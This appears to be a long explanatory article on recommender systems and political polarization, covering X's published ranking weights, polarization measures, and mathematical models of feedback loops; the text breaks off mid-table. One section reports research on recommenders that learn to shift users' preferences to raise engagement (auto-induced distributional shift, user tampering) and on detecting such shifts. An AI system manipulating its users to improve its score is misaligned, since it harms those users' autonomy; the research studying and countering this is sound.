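# Recommender systems in polarized environments

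## How feeds are ranked and what polarization means

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as posts on a social network, videos on YouTube or TikTok, films on Netflix, or products in an online shop. These systems select much of what billions of people see, and most of the large ones do so by predicting engagement, which means measurable reactions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. Many of these people live in societies that were split into camps before they had feeds. They disagree with the other camp about policy, dislike the people in it, or both. Researchers, campaigners and legislators have argued for more than a decade about whether recommender systems widen the split, but they are often vague about what the software computes and what they mean by "polarization".

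### From a pool of posts to a ranked feed

The simplest feed is chronological. It shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, without any prediction, and researchers usually take it as their baseline. Engagement-based ranking orders posts by how much the system predicts that the user will engage with them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, describe this as ranking by revealed preferences, which treats a reaction to a post as a sign that the user wanted to see it. Stated preferences, meaning what users say they want when asked, can differ. For example, a user might reply angrily to a post but say they didn't want to see it.

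In a March 2023 engineering post, Twitter (renamed X that July) explained how its feed worked. Users were posting about 500 million tweets a day, and for each request the system gathered roughly 1,500 candidates, on average half from accounts the user followed and half from strangers. It favoured followed accounts that the user was likely to interact with, and found strangers' tweets largely through what the user's contacts and people with similar interests had reacted to. A neural network with about 48 million parameters, trained continuously on past interactions, then estimated ten probabilities for each tweet, such as the chance that the user would like, reply to or retweet it. The system combined these into a single score, sorted the tweets by score, and applied some rules for variety before mixing in advertisements. The whole process ran about five billion times a day and took less than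 1.5 seconds.

The combining step is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀

Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction, and each w is the weight the company gives that reaction. The network learns to predict the probabilities from data, but people choose the weights, which determine how much each kind of reaction counts in the ranking.

### A worked example with the weights of 2023

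Twitter published its weights that spring in a file separate from the code. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who analysed the release for the Knight First Amendment Institute, thought the weights were its most important part, since no major platform had published such a formula before. Amnesty International's *UK* (2025), a technical explainer on X and the British riots of 2024, lists all ten. A like counted 0.5, a retweet 1, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the tweet's author then engaged with 75. Three signs of interest in the author or the conversation counted between 10 and 12, and watching more than half of a video counted 0.005. Feedback such as "show less", a block or a mute counted −74, and a report −369. Twitter had apparently halved the weight for replies soon after the release, since an early reading passed on by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, valued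 a reply at 27 retweets.

Suppose the system must rank two posts for one user. The first is a photograph of a friend's new baby, and the second is a post mocking the party the user votes for. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and the weights are Twitter's.

| Predicted reaction | Weight | Baby photo: chance | Baby photo: points | Sneer: chance | Sneer: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
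| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 3% | 0.015 |
| Retweet | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.4% | 0.054 | 5% | 0.675 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 0.04% | 0.030 | 0.4% | 0.300 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.05% | −0.037 | 0.4% | −0.296 |
| Report | −369 | 0% | 0 | 0.02% | −0.074 |
| **Score** | | | **0.167** | | **0.630** |

The user is almost seven times as likely to like the photograph, yet the sneer scores nearly four times as high, entirely because of the reply terms. The score does not distinguish a furious reply from a delighted one. Amnesty International bases its case on this point, and says it found no evidence that the ranking system assessed a tweet's substance before promoting it, apart from separate filters for content that broke the rules.

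The arithmetic supports that argument only for certain predicted probabilities. If the predicted chance of negative feedback on the sneer rises from 0.4% to just over 1%, the two posts score the same. The weights multiply the predicted chance that one reader will react, not the number of reactions a post has received, so they do not show how many likes a reply is worth. A higher score also does not increase a post's audience proportionally. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by between two and four, and Narayanan warned that the gain in reach could be smaller or larger than that, depending on the user and the tweet. The scores alone therefore cannot establish whether the ranking amplified hostile tweets, but Milli and colleagues measured this and found that it showed them more often than a chronological feed would.

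### What X's published code does in 2026

X has since rebuilt the system and published far more of it. The first release, in January 2026, included a model whose architecture derives from the language model Grok-1, according to PPC Land. By May, X was describing a single model, Phoenix, that ranks posts from followed accounts together with posts from the wider network, again by a weighted combination of predicted engagements. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X published the working weights on 13 August, along with the code it uses to train and run Phoenix. A like still counted 0.5 and a repost 1, but a reply had fallen to 5. Sending a post to someone by copying its link counted 20. The negative weights were −43.2 for "not interested", −31.2 for a block, −58.8 for a mute and −234 for a report.

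Those changes reverse the ranking in the example. With the same invented probabilities, counting only likes, reposts, replies, "not interested" and reports, the photograph now scores 0.118 and the sneer 0.055. The order flips back if the user and both posters follow each other. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, X adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts between mutual followers, raising it to 20. The sneer then scores 0.805 and the photograph 0.178. Hostile posts may therefore have an advantage in the feed when they come from mutual followers rather than strangers.

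The walk-through lists about sixty predictions per post and several adjustments made after these are summed. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and the share falls towards a minimum of 25% for later posts. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. Another step reorders the list so that neighbouring posts are less similar, which is not the same as balancing political camps.

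X's developers say the penalty for reports is large because a report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so its weight has to be large to matter at all. They wrote this in the code in reply to the many readers who had wrongly concluded in August that one report cancels 468 likes. According to Antipov, they also explained that a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. In a divided population, a post that one camp reports in large numbers would therefore keep much of its standing in the other camp's feeds.

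X keeps adjusting its ranking weights. According to *X AI Algorithm Update* by Mick, a user who goes through each release, the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 by early December and the penalty for "not interested" to −55.72. X has also added labels for posts designed to attract replies, and says these posts earn no points for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that this rule is active, because the setting is not in the public code. If it is active, X has begun to distinguish some replies from others, although a label for such posts might not catch a sincere insult.

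Published ranking code of this kind leaves out the most important material, the data on users' past behaviour. Narayanan argued in 2023 that two different algorithms trained on the same data behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets, because the patterns in a feed come from that behaviour. X's August release includes synthetic data, which outsiders can use to study how the system works but not to find out what Republicans or Democrats saw in their feeds.

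### Learning a person's taste from other people

The predicted probabilities build on an older idea, collaborative filtering, which recommends items liked by people whose past reactions resemble the user's. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, illustrate it with a viewer named Peter who likes three films. The system looks for other people who liked the same three and finds that all of them also liked *Forrest Gump* and two of them liked *Pulp Fiction*, so it recommends the films to Peter in that order. It needs no information about plot, genre or cast. Similarly, it can sort political posts without an engineer labelling them as left or right, because someone who has liked three posts popular in one camp will receive other posts that camp likes.

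Matrix factorization does the same job with a few hidden traits. The system gives every user u a list of numbers p_u and every item i a list q_i, typically 20 to 100 numbers long. It predicts the user's reaction with the score s(u, i) = p_u · q_i, which it calculates by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. For example, one trait might run from horror to romance and another from comedy to drama. If Alice has the values (0.9, 0.6) and *Titanic* has (0.8, 0.9), the score is 0.72 + 0.54 = 1.26, while *Scary Movie* at (−0.8, −0.7) gets −1.14. Training adjusts these values until the scores reproduce the reactions already on record, and the system then uses them to predict the missing reactions. The method came to dominate during the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting film ratings that ran from 2006 to 2009, and current neural systems still place users and items in a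 shared space. Twitter used a version of it to sort users into about 145,000 overlapping communities. If a population has two camps, a trait that distinguishes them explains many reactions at once, so training is likely to find it.

### Three meanings of polarization

Ideological polarization is the distance between camps' positions on issues. If supporters of two parties average 3 and 5 on a seven-point scale about immigration, and ten years later average 2 and 6, the distance has doubled.

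Affective polarization is dislike of the opposing party's supporters relative to one's own. It can grow even when policy positions don't change, since people who want nearly the same tax rate may still despise each other. Survey researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which respondents rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) degrees. Someone who rates the party they support (the in-party) at 80 degrees and the party they oppose (the out-party) at 25 has a gap of 55. Because the gap shrinks equally when a person warms to opponents and when the person sours on allies, many studies report the out-party rating by itself. Respondents may also use the scale differently, giving different ratings to the same feeling, though comparing randomly assigned groups removes much of this problem. Random assignment doesn't resolve ambiguity about whom respondents are rating, since they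 may think of leaders when asked about a party and of neighbours when asked about its voters.

Computer scientists who work on recommenders often use "polarization" to mean a two-peaked pattern of ratings. A film that 500 people give one star and 500 give five has the same average as a film that everyone gives three, but only the first is polarizing in this sense. Badami and colleagues use the word this way in their study of rating data. The pattern is a property of an item and its audience, and it can appear in ratings of a horror film or a blue cheese without any political parties or ill will. A finding about such ratings is therefore weak evidence about hostility between voters unless someone shows that the two are correlated.

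Many studies of feeds add further confusion because they measure posts rather than people. Milli and colleagues score a tweet's partisanship by how far readers place it from the centre, on a scale from −2 for far left to +2 for far right. A feed can become more partisan by this measure without any change in the person reading it.

### The feedback loop, link by link

The best-known name for this worry comes from *The Filter Bubble*, a 2011 book by the internet activist Eli Pariser. *The Filter Bubble* argued that personalization would limit each user to information that fits their past behaviour. This is a claim about exposure, and it does not by itself show that narrow exposure leads to extreme or hostile attitudes.

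*When do recommender systems amplify user preferences* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Facebook, describes the simplest form of the feedback loop between a recommender system and its user. The system offers a varied set of items, the user reacts to some of them, the system narrows the next set accordingly, and the user's taste drifts towards what is on offer. For a divided population, it helps to split this loop into four links that researchers can test separately.

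1. Reactions change recommendations.
2. Recommendations change exposure.
3. Exposure changes attitudes.
4. Attitudes change reactions.

The first link is almost built in, since engagement-based systems train on reactions, but its strength depends on design. Bhagat and colleagues' model has a parameter for how tightly recommendations concentrate on the top-scoring items, and a looser setting weakens the narrowing. The second link is less automatic, because people scroll past recommendations and find material by other routes. Milli and colleagues note that research on YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from outside. Most of the public worry is about the third link, which models tend to assume. Bhagat and colleagues, for instance, assume a slight drift towards items that match the user's preferences. The fourth link concerns behaviour, for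 example whether a person who has grown colder towards the out-party becomes more likely to reply to a post that mocks it.

De Pasquale and colleagues write the user's half of the loop as x(t+1) = f(x(t), r(t)) and y(t) = g(x(t), r(t)), where x is the user's state, which may include opinions, r is the recommended content and y is the user's reaction. The function f is the third link in the loop and g is the fourth. The loop's strength depends on all its links together, so showing that one link exists does not establish whether the loop matters. If, as a rough linear approximation, each link passes on half of any change it receives, one trip round the loop returns a sixteenth of the original change, and all the repeated trips together add about 7% to it. If each link passes on 97%, one trip returns almost nine tenths, and the total comes to nearly nine times the original change. If a whole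 trip returns more than 100%, the linear approximation never settles.

### Which evidence can test which link

Mathematical models and simulations can run all four links together for thousands of rounds, which no experiment on people can do. They show what would happen if attitudes responded to exposure in a given way, but researchers need other evidence to determine whether attitudes do respond that way.

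An audit measures from outside what a live system shows to real or artificial accounts. With artificial accounts, the researcher controls every reaction and observes how the recommendations change. This tests the first link cleanly, but the accounts have no attitudes to change. Audits of real accounts provide evidence on the second link. Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts they followed. They then asked the users about every tweet, without grouping the tweets by feed. The comparison shows what ranking adds to people's own choice of whom to follow. They also asked how readers felt about the political out-group after each tweet, which provides some evidence on the third link, though only for the moment of reading.

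Experiments that switch ranking on or off for randomly chosen users and survey them weeks later test the second and third links together. When such an experiment finds no change in attitudes, the ranking may have barely altered what people saw, or seeing different things may not have moved them. Researchers need a record of the feeds to tell which. Field trials that re-rank people's own feeds change one feature, such as the position of hostile posts, so researchers know how exposure changed and can test the third link more nearly on its own. Both designs usually change the feeds of only a small share of users, so they miss the effects of creators adapting to the ranking. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that creators do shift towards formats that earn engagement, including emotionally charged ones.

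Records of harm, such as investigations of riots, start at the far end of the chain. They can document what circulated and who acted, but they seldom isolate the effect of ranking. Amnesty International criticizes X but concedes that heightened activity in a crisis and users' resharing may also have enlarged the audiences it counted. The most direct evidence for the fourth link would combine people's survey answers with logs of what they then liked, shared and replied to. Platforms hold those logs, and Narayanan wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that by 2023 Twitter had almost entirely shut down the limited data access that outsiders used for observational research.

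## Models of one user and one recommender

The feedback loop between one user and one recommender on a single issue can be written in a few lines of algebra. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) models this loop for a reader of an online news aggregator that tries to collect as many clicks as possible. The model can be solved with school algebra, so it is easy to see which assumptions produce the polarization. Several later models extend it.

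### How the model works

The user holds an opinion o between −1 and +1, running for example from firm opposition to immigration to firm support. In each round the aggregator shows one article, whose position p is either −1 or +1. The opinion then becomes

o(t+1) = a·o(0) + b·o(t) + c·p(t)

where a, b and c are weights that are not negative and add up to 1. The new opinion is therefore a weighted average of the opinion the user started with, the opinion the user holds now, and the article.

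A user with opinion o clicks on an article with position p with probability 1/2 + o·p/2. A user at 0.2 clicks on 60% of positive articles and 40% of negative ones, while a user at +1 clicks on every positive article and no negative ones. This confirmation bias, a preference for material that fits one's existing view, affects only clicks. The user's opinion moves towards every article shown, because Rossi and colleagues assume that a headline can influence people who never open the article.

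The aggregator first shows one article of each position in random order. It then compares the share of positive articles the user has clicked with the share of negative ones. It shows an article from the position with the higher share with probability 1−e, and one from the other position with probability e. At e = 0.5 the choice of position is random, and the smaller e is, the more closely the feed follows past clicks.

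Suppose positive articles take the lead and keep it. The average position shown is then (1−e) − e = 1−2e. Once the mean opinion has stopped changing, it must satisfy

o = a·o(0) + b·o + c(1−2e)

and since 1−b = a+c, this gives

o = [a·o(0) + c(1−2e)] / (a+c)

The long-run opinion is an average of the starting opinion and the feed's average position, with weights a and c. The weight b affects how quickly the user reaches that opinion but not its value. The click rate is (1−e)(1/2 + o/2) + e(1/2 − o/2), which simplifies to 1/2 + (1−2e)·o/2.

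### A mildly positive user

Take a = 0.1, b = 0.8, c = 0.1 and a user who starts at 0.2.

| e | Opinion if +1 leads | Click rate | Opinion if −1 leads | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (random articles) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.59 | −0.15 | 0.54 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.75 | −0.35 | 0.66 |

Random articles halve the user's opinion because they average zero and carry as much weight as the starting opinion. Tight personalization almost triples that opinion if the aggregator settles on positive articles.

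The aggregator can also settle on the side the user mildly disagrees with. With these numbers, there is a 16% chance that the user clicks on the first negative article and ignores the first positive one, and a 35% chance of the reverse. An early lead for negative articles can then last, because seeing them makes the user more negative and so more likely to click on them. The user's long-run opinion becomes [a·o(0) − c(1−2e)] / (a+c), and the user ends up on the other side of the issue.

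A negative lead lasts only if it produces a negative opinion, which requires o(0) < (c/a)(1−2e). At e = 0.05 this limit is 0.9, so the aggregator can settle on either positive or negative articles for the user with o(0) = 0.2. At e = 0.4 the limit falls to 0.2, so the aggregator can no longer settle on negative articles for this user.

Rossi and colleagues derive the same formulas, and their simulations agree with them. In one run with a = c = 0.15, a starting opinion of 0.3 and e = 0.05, the opinion was often around 0.65, while the formula gives a mean of 0.60. The mean is lower because the opinion approaches 0.65 while only positive articles arrive, and an occasional negative one pulls it down. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of 21 starting opinions, and the results fell into two bands along the two predicted lines. With a = 0.2 and c = 0.1, users who start beyond 0.45 on either side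 should in theory always get articles from their own side, and the simulations fit this closely. The formulas assume that one side keeps the lead from the start, but in at least one run negative articles led early on and positive ones later overtook them.

### Extremity pays in clicks

In the table, the click rate rises as the opinion moves away from zero. Part of the increase occurs because the aggregator learns which side the user prefers. If the user's opinion stayed at 0.20, an aggregator with e = 0.05 would still raise the click rate from 0.50 to 0.59 this way. The remaining rise, from 0.59 to 0.75, is almost two thirds of the total and occurs because the user's opinion has moved to 0.55.

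Randomness reduces the shift in opinion but also reduces clicks. Raising e from 0.05 to 0.25 cuts the shift, measured against random articles, from 0.45 to 0.25 (44%) and the gain in clicks from 0.25 to 0.09 (65%). Rossi and colleagues show that the gain depends partly on the square of the shift, so a platform that starts from tight personalization loses the most clicks in its first steps away from it.

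De Pasquale and colleagues consider random articles a crude remedy because many will not interest the user. They suggest requiring a minimum exposure to each viewpoint and then choosing the most relevant items that meet the requirement. A supporter of immigration who follows farming might get an article about farm labour that is critical of immigration. This should lose fewer clicks than a random choice, but it requires a model in which users have more than one trait, unlike this one.

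### Three algorithms and a shelf of red and blue books

The click rule comes from an older paper, *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (Dandekar, Goel and Lee, 2012), which used it to compare three simplified recommendation algorithms. In the paper's model, people own books that are either red or blue, and the algorithms have data on who owns which book but not on the books' colours. A biased user whose books are 70% red accepts 70% of the red books recommended and 30% of the blue ones. An unbiased user accepts both colours equally often. An algorithm polarizes a user who owns mostly red books if red books make up a larger share of the accepted recommendations than of the books the user already owns.

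All three algorithms recommend books from the shelves of people who own a book the user also owns. SimpleSALSA picks a random book from the user's shelf, then a random owner of that book, and recommends a random book from that owner's shelf. SimplePPR repeats these steps many times and recommends the book it reaches most often. SimpleICF picks one random book from the user's shelf, repeats the remaining steps many times from that book, and recommends the book it reaches most often.

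Dandekar and colleagues proved that, in very large collections, SimplePPR polarizes both biased and unbiased users, while SimpleSALSA and SimpleICF polarize only biased ones. The table gives a worked example for a user whose shelf is 70% red, in a population whose shelves are spread evenly from all blue to all red.

| Algorithm | Red share of recommendations | Red share accepted by an unbiased user | Red share accepted by a biased user |
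|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSALSA | 57% | 57% | 75% |
| SimpleICF | 70% | 70% | 84% |
| SimplePPR | 100% | 100% | 100% |

SimpleSALSA and SimplePPR take the same walks. Only 57% of the walks end at red books, but each red book is slightly easier to reach than each blue one, so an algorithm that always picks the book reached most often recommends only red books. In the news model, a small e similarly turns a slight lead in clicks into a feed that is 95% one-sided. Polarization here means only that a shelf becomes more uniform.

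### When preferences run away

The example's user never moves beyond 0.60, even with e = 0, because the starting opinion acts as an anchor. Without it (a = 0), the opinion would settle at 1−2e regardless of where the user began, as long as positive articles led. De Pasquale and colleagues illustrate the loop with a model that has no anchor. In that model, if the system shows only matching content, users who start slightly to one side of the midpoint all drift to the extreme on that side.

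In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) derived general conditions for such runaway preferences. They model a user's interest in an item as a number that can grow without limit, and assume that the system keeps showing the item forever. Interest is weakly degenerate if it strays arbitrarily far from its starting value, even if it sometimes returns. This happens if there is some threshold above which interest always has a chance of rising and below which it always has a chance of falling. Interest is strongly degenerate if it moves away for good. This happens if, in addition, single steps have a maximum size and, far from the threshold, the average step moves interest further away by at least some fixed amount.

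The news model does not meet these conditions, although they look mild. Jiang and colleagues also treat the simple case in which each round multiplies interest by a fixed number and adds a constant. Interest diverges if the multiplier is above 1 and settles if it is between −1 and 1. With a constant stream of positive articles, the news model has this form with a multiplier of b (0.8 in the example), so interest settles. Whether preferences diverge therefore depends on how people respond to repetition.

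Jiang and colleagues assumed runaway dynamics in their simulations and compared how fast five recommenders produced them. Each recommender chose 5 of 100 items per round for 5,000 rounds. Interests ran away under all five, fastest when the recommender had information on which items would gain interest most quickly and slowest when it chose at random. Adding a little noise to a recommender that had data on the user's current interests sped up the process, because the noise led it to items whose appeal grew faster. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the process. In the news model, by contrast, every increase in e reduces the shift. The best remedy was continual random exploration combined with a steady supply of new items, so that no item had to appear forever. However, a political camp can produce new posts with the same message indefinitely, and these may not help if the user's interest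 is in the message.

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues object in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021) that this analysis treats items as unrelated, whereas collaborative filtering works because a reaction to one item predicts reactions to others. They study matrix factorization instead. Their recommender chooses items at random, with a higher probability for items with higher predicted scores, and updates its estimate of the user after each reaction. They assume that the user likes high-scoring items slightly more than the system predicts, and low-scoring items slightly less.

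This assumption leads almost directly to runaway preferences. In their formula, when the system predicts a 62% chance that a user of medium sensitivity will like an item, the true chance is 79%. Once the system has learned this and predicts 79%, the true chance is 85%, and the prediction never catches up. Kalimeris and colleagues proved that if the items vary along every trait in the model, the estimates can settle only where they show no preferences at all, and that the slightest preference moves them away from that point. The estimated preferences then grow stronger in every round, though the proof gives no rate, so the growth could be slow. The user's taste in the model depends on the system's latest estimate and never on where the user began, so nothing pulls it back toward that starting point.

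In simulations with synthetic items and with film and song ratings, the predicted chance of a like moved towards 0 or 1 in every case. The feed also narrowed to items resembling the user's initial preferences. Updating the estimates more slowly weakened both effects. When most items of a problematic type were removed, the recommender still found the remaining ones for interested users, even when those items made up only 0.1% of all items.

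Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They selected users whose recommended videos had averaged more than a quarter borderline content, in this case mild nudity, over a week. They multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for about 37,000 of these users and left the scores unchanged for a control group of the same size. Over three weeks, the treated users saw progressively less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This shows that a platform can interrupt narrow exposure without losing engagement, at least for this kind of content. The experiment measured what people saw and did on the platform, so it is not evidence that the original feed had changed anyone's taste.

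### The incentive to change the user

The aggregator in the news model chooses articles using only past clicks, and the drift in the user's opinion is a side effect. If engineers trained a system to maximize clicks over months, the training would reward causing that drift, because the user in the example clicks on 59% of articles at an opinion of 0.20 and on 75% at 0.55.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) explain that a system judged by how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score either by predicting better or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. For instance, an outlet that publishes inflammatory material may drive moderates away, which leaves a more predictable audience. The incentive to change users exists whenever doing so would improve the score, but a myopic learner, which counts only the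 immediate result of each choice, usually does not act on it. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden in that case, and warn that a seemingly harmless change in training can lead the system to act on it.

Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated news service. Seeing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. They trained some recommenders in the ordinary way and others in groups of 20, regularly replacing the least accurate fifth of each group with copies of the most accurate fifth. The group method produced accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. The effect appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its earlier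 influence, worked as a countermeasure in simple tests but not in the news simulation. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shift into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that the training method can enlarge it.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize reward over a series of actions, which makes the incentive to change users' preferences explicit. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) reports a simulation in which a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to change simulated users' content preferences through its recommendations and exploit the change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes a way to detect such shifts before launch. The method learns from data how preferences respond to recommendations, predicts the shifts a new system would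 cause, and compares them with shifts its designers consider safe. In simulations, both myopic recommenders, which maximize only immediate reward, and reinforcement-learning recommenders stayed much closer to the safe shifts when training penalized departures from them. The method still requires someone to decide which shifts are safe, and its estimates cannot be checked against people's true preferences, which nobody can observe.

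None of these three works shows that a deployed system has learned to change its users to increase later engagement. De Pasquale and colleagues wrote in 2026 that reinforcement-learning recommenders remain largely experimental and not yet widely used. X's published ranking formulas have a myopic objective, the sum of predicted reactions to individual posts. However, a company that tests versions of its ranking for months and keeps the one with the highest engagement is selecting for long-run effects, much as the group training did, and might unintentionally favour a version that changes users. Myopic systems can also shift opinions as a side effect, as the news aggregator does.

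A platform that tries to prevent harm can fail badly if it treats its users' preferences as fixed. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2024) models a recommender that never shows harmful items, although users can find them elsewhere. If preferences are fixed, the list that gets the most clicks also minimizes harm, because a user who clicks on a recommendation does not go looking elsewhere, so adding a penalty for harm does not change the ranking. If preferences move towards whatever people choose, the same list can steer them towards harmful material outside the platform. A platform may therefore need to predict how its users' preferences will change to protect them, and it could use the same predictions to exploit them.

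### Users who ration their clicks

The users in these models do not notice how the recommendations affect them. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) extends the news model to users who do notice. These users move towards an article only if they click on it, and drift back towards their original opinion when they don't. They value both reading and staying close to their original opinion.

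The researchers compared three clicking habits, mostly for a platform that keeps recommending the same position. The opinion of a user who always clicks settles between the original opinion and the recommended one. With the weights in their numerical example, someone who starts at −1 and sees only content at +1 would settle at about 0.38, on the opposite side of the issue. A user who halves the number of clicks each period eventually stops clicking and returns to −1, but gets nothing more from the platform. A third user cuts back only when the opinion has moved further than a chosen tolerance. In the example, this user began each period within 0.1 of the original opinion, kept reading, and did best of the three overall. The platform earned most from the user who always clicked.

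So the drift is avoidable in principle, but the third habit requires people to remember their original opinion and notice how far they have moved. Recovery is also quick in the model. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh assume that the original opinion counts at least as much as the current one, so at least half of any drift disappears in each round without a click. For the user in the earlier example, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, only a ninth would disappear. The modeled platform does not respond when the user cuts back, but a real one might try other content.

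### How much depends on the assumptions

With only one issue, every article relates to the same opinion. Suppose instead that one article in ten concerns immigration and the opinion drifts back in the other rounds, as it does for Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's users. With e = 0.05, the user who started at 0.2 would settle at 0.26 instead of 0.55. Recommendations could therefore move someone who reads a lot of political news a long way but hardly affect someone who reads mostly about sport and cooking.

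The restriction to two positions matters just as much. A user at 0.2 has no moderate article to click on, so an aggregator that selects for agreement must offer an extreme one. If articles could take any position and people preferred those closest to their own view, the best choice for this user would be an article at 0.2, which would leave the user's opinion unchanged. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulates users who can like, dislike or ignore content with a range of positions. Including neutral content reduced polarization when few positions were available, and the content did little to change opinions when many were available. The simulations also differ from the news model in having many users and letting popular content spread.

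The assumption that people always move towards what they see has some support. Rossi and colleagues cite experiments in which people's opinions were closer together after a discussion than before it. But Dandekar and colleagues based their theory of opinions on a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which people who read the same inconclusive evidence became more extreme in opposite directions. The participants had accepted the evidence that suited them and criticized the rest. In Dandekar and colleagues' model, a person in whom this bias is strong enough moves to an extreme even when the surrounding opinions are perfectly balanced, while a person with a weak bias does not.

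If such bias is common, randomness may fail as a remedy. As an extreme case, suppose every negative article moves the user at 0.2 as far in the positive direction as a positive article would. The opinion then settles at 0.60 for every value of e, and mixing in opposing articles reduces clicks without moderating the user's opinion.

The click rule is also open to doubt. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that people also engage with content that offends or enrages them. If the user at 0.2 clicked more on negative articles but still moved towards whatever appeared, the aggregator would show mostly negative articles and pull the opinion back towards neutral. If the user clicked on negative articles in anger and moved away from them, the opinion would rise to 0.60 while the feed remained mostly negative. A feed full of opposing views could therefore accompany either moderation or growing extremity,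 and researchers could not tell which from clicks alone.

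## Models and simulations of divided populations

Collaborative filtering makes each person's feed depend on everyone else's reactions, and people may disagree before the recommender starts. Badami, Nasraoui and Shafto (*PrCP*, 2018) studied what a recommender does with ratings that already fall into two camps.

### A recommender trained on split ratings

Badami and colleagues give each item a polarization score from 0 to 1. They compute it with a model trained on hand-labelled rating histograms of real items, not with a formula. In their examples, a film whose ratings peak at both ends of the scale scores 1, but one whose ratings are spread evenly scores 0, even though its viewers disagree a great deal. The score therefore measures whether ratings form two opposed groups rather than disagreement in general.

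They then simulated 50 users and 200 items, half of them red and half blue. In the main version, users who prefer red rate every red item 7 to 10 and every blue item 1 to 4, and users who prefer blue do the reverse. Each user starts with ratings for 100 items. The recommender uses a variant of matrix factorization with five hidden traits that cannot be negative. In each of 100 rounds, it lists five items the user has not rated, and the user rates one of them. Users who preferred red saw no blue items until they had run out of red ones.

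Users' tastes do not change in this simulation, and the result follows almost directly from their ratings. Even a perfect predictor would show all the red items first to a user who rates every red item above every blue one. One-sided exposure can therefore come from accurate predictions about people who are already divided.

Badami and colleagues' remedy is to soften extreme ratings before training. Their method lowers high ratings and raises low ones by an amount that depends on the item's polarization score and on a "discovery factor" between 0 and 1 that each user chooses. A platform could apply it without altering the recommender, because it changes only the data. They preferred this to inserting random items from the other side, which they expected to annoy users and to help only for a while.

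With softened ratings, about 5% to 7% of items came from the opposite side by one of Badami and colleagues' two measures. The other measure varied erratically, between 2.9% and 28%. Accuracy fell sharply, with the error on unseen ratings rising from 139 to between 800 and 813. Badami and colleagues label these figures mean squared errors, but they are too large to be averages per rating. A prediction within the 1-to-10 scale can miss by at most 9, which gives a squared error of 81. The loss of accuracy in rating points therefore can't be determined from these figures.

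The effect of one user's discovery factor also depended on other users' settings. When a single user set it to 0.7 and all others left it at 0, that user's opposite-side share was 7.0%. When all 50 users set it to 1, the average share was only 5.0%. Such a control could therefore have less effect on a platform as more people use it.

### Users who start out identical

Badami and colleagues built polarization into their data. *The effect of Collaborative–Filtering based Recommendation Algorithms on Opinion Polarization* (Bellina, Castellano and colleagues, 2023) instead starts with identical users and tests whether collaborative filtering alone can divide them.

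In their model, users repeatedly click on one of M items, and the system records only how often each user has clicked on each item. The probability that the next click by user u goes to item i is

P(u, i) = Σ_v [s_uv^α / Σ_w s_uw^α] · [r_vi^β / Σ_j r_vj^β]

where s_uv measures how similar the click histories of users u and v are, and r_vi is the number of times v has clicked on i. The formula describes two draws. The recommender first draws a person, possibly u, and favours people similar to u. It then draws an item from that person's history and favours items the person has clicked on often. The similarity bias α sets how strongly the first draw favours similar people, and the popularity bias β sets how strongly the second favours frequent choices.

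Suppose someone has clicked on one item 20 times and on another 10 times. With β = 1, the recommender draws the leading item from this history 67% of the time, matching its share of past clicks. With β = 2, it draws that item 80% of the time, so the lead tends to grow until one item takes every click. With β = 0.5, the figure is 59%, so the lead shrinks until clicks are spread evenly.

The similarity bias α determines whether a minority preference survives. Suppose there are two items, and 25 of 100 users click on item A 99% of the time while the other 75 click on item B 99% of the time. The similarity between users from different camps is then about 0.02. If β is so large that the recommender always draws a person's favourite item, then with α = 2 it shows members of the minority item A 99.9% of the time, which strengthens their preference. With α = 0.5, it shows them item A only 70% of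 the time, and they gradually join the majority.

In large populations, the two thresholds divide the outcomes as follows.

| | Similarity bias below 1 | Similarity bias above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Popularity bias below 1** | Disorder: everyone clicks on everything equally | Disorder |
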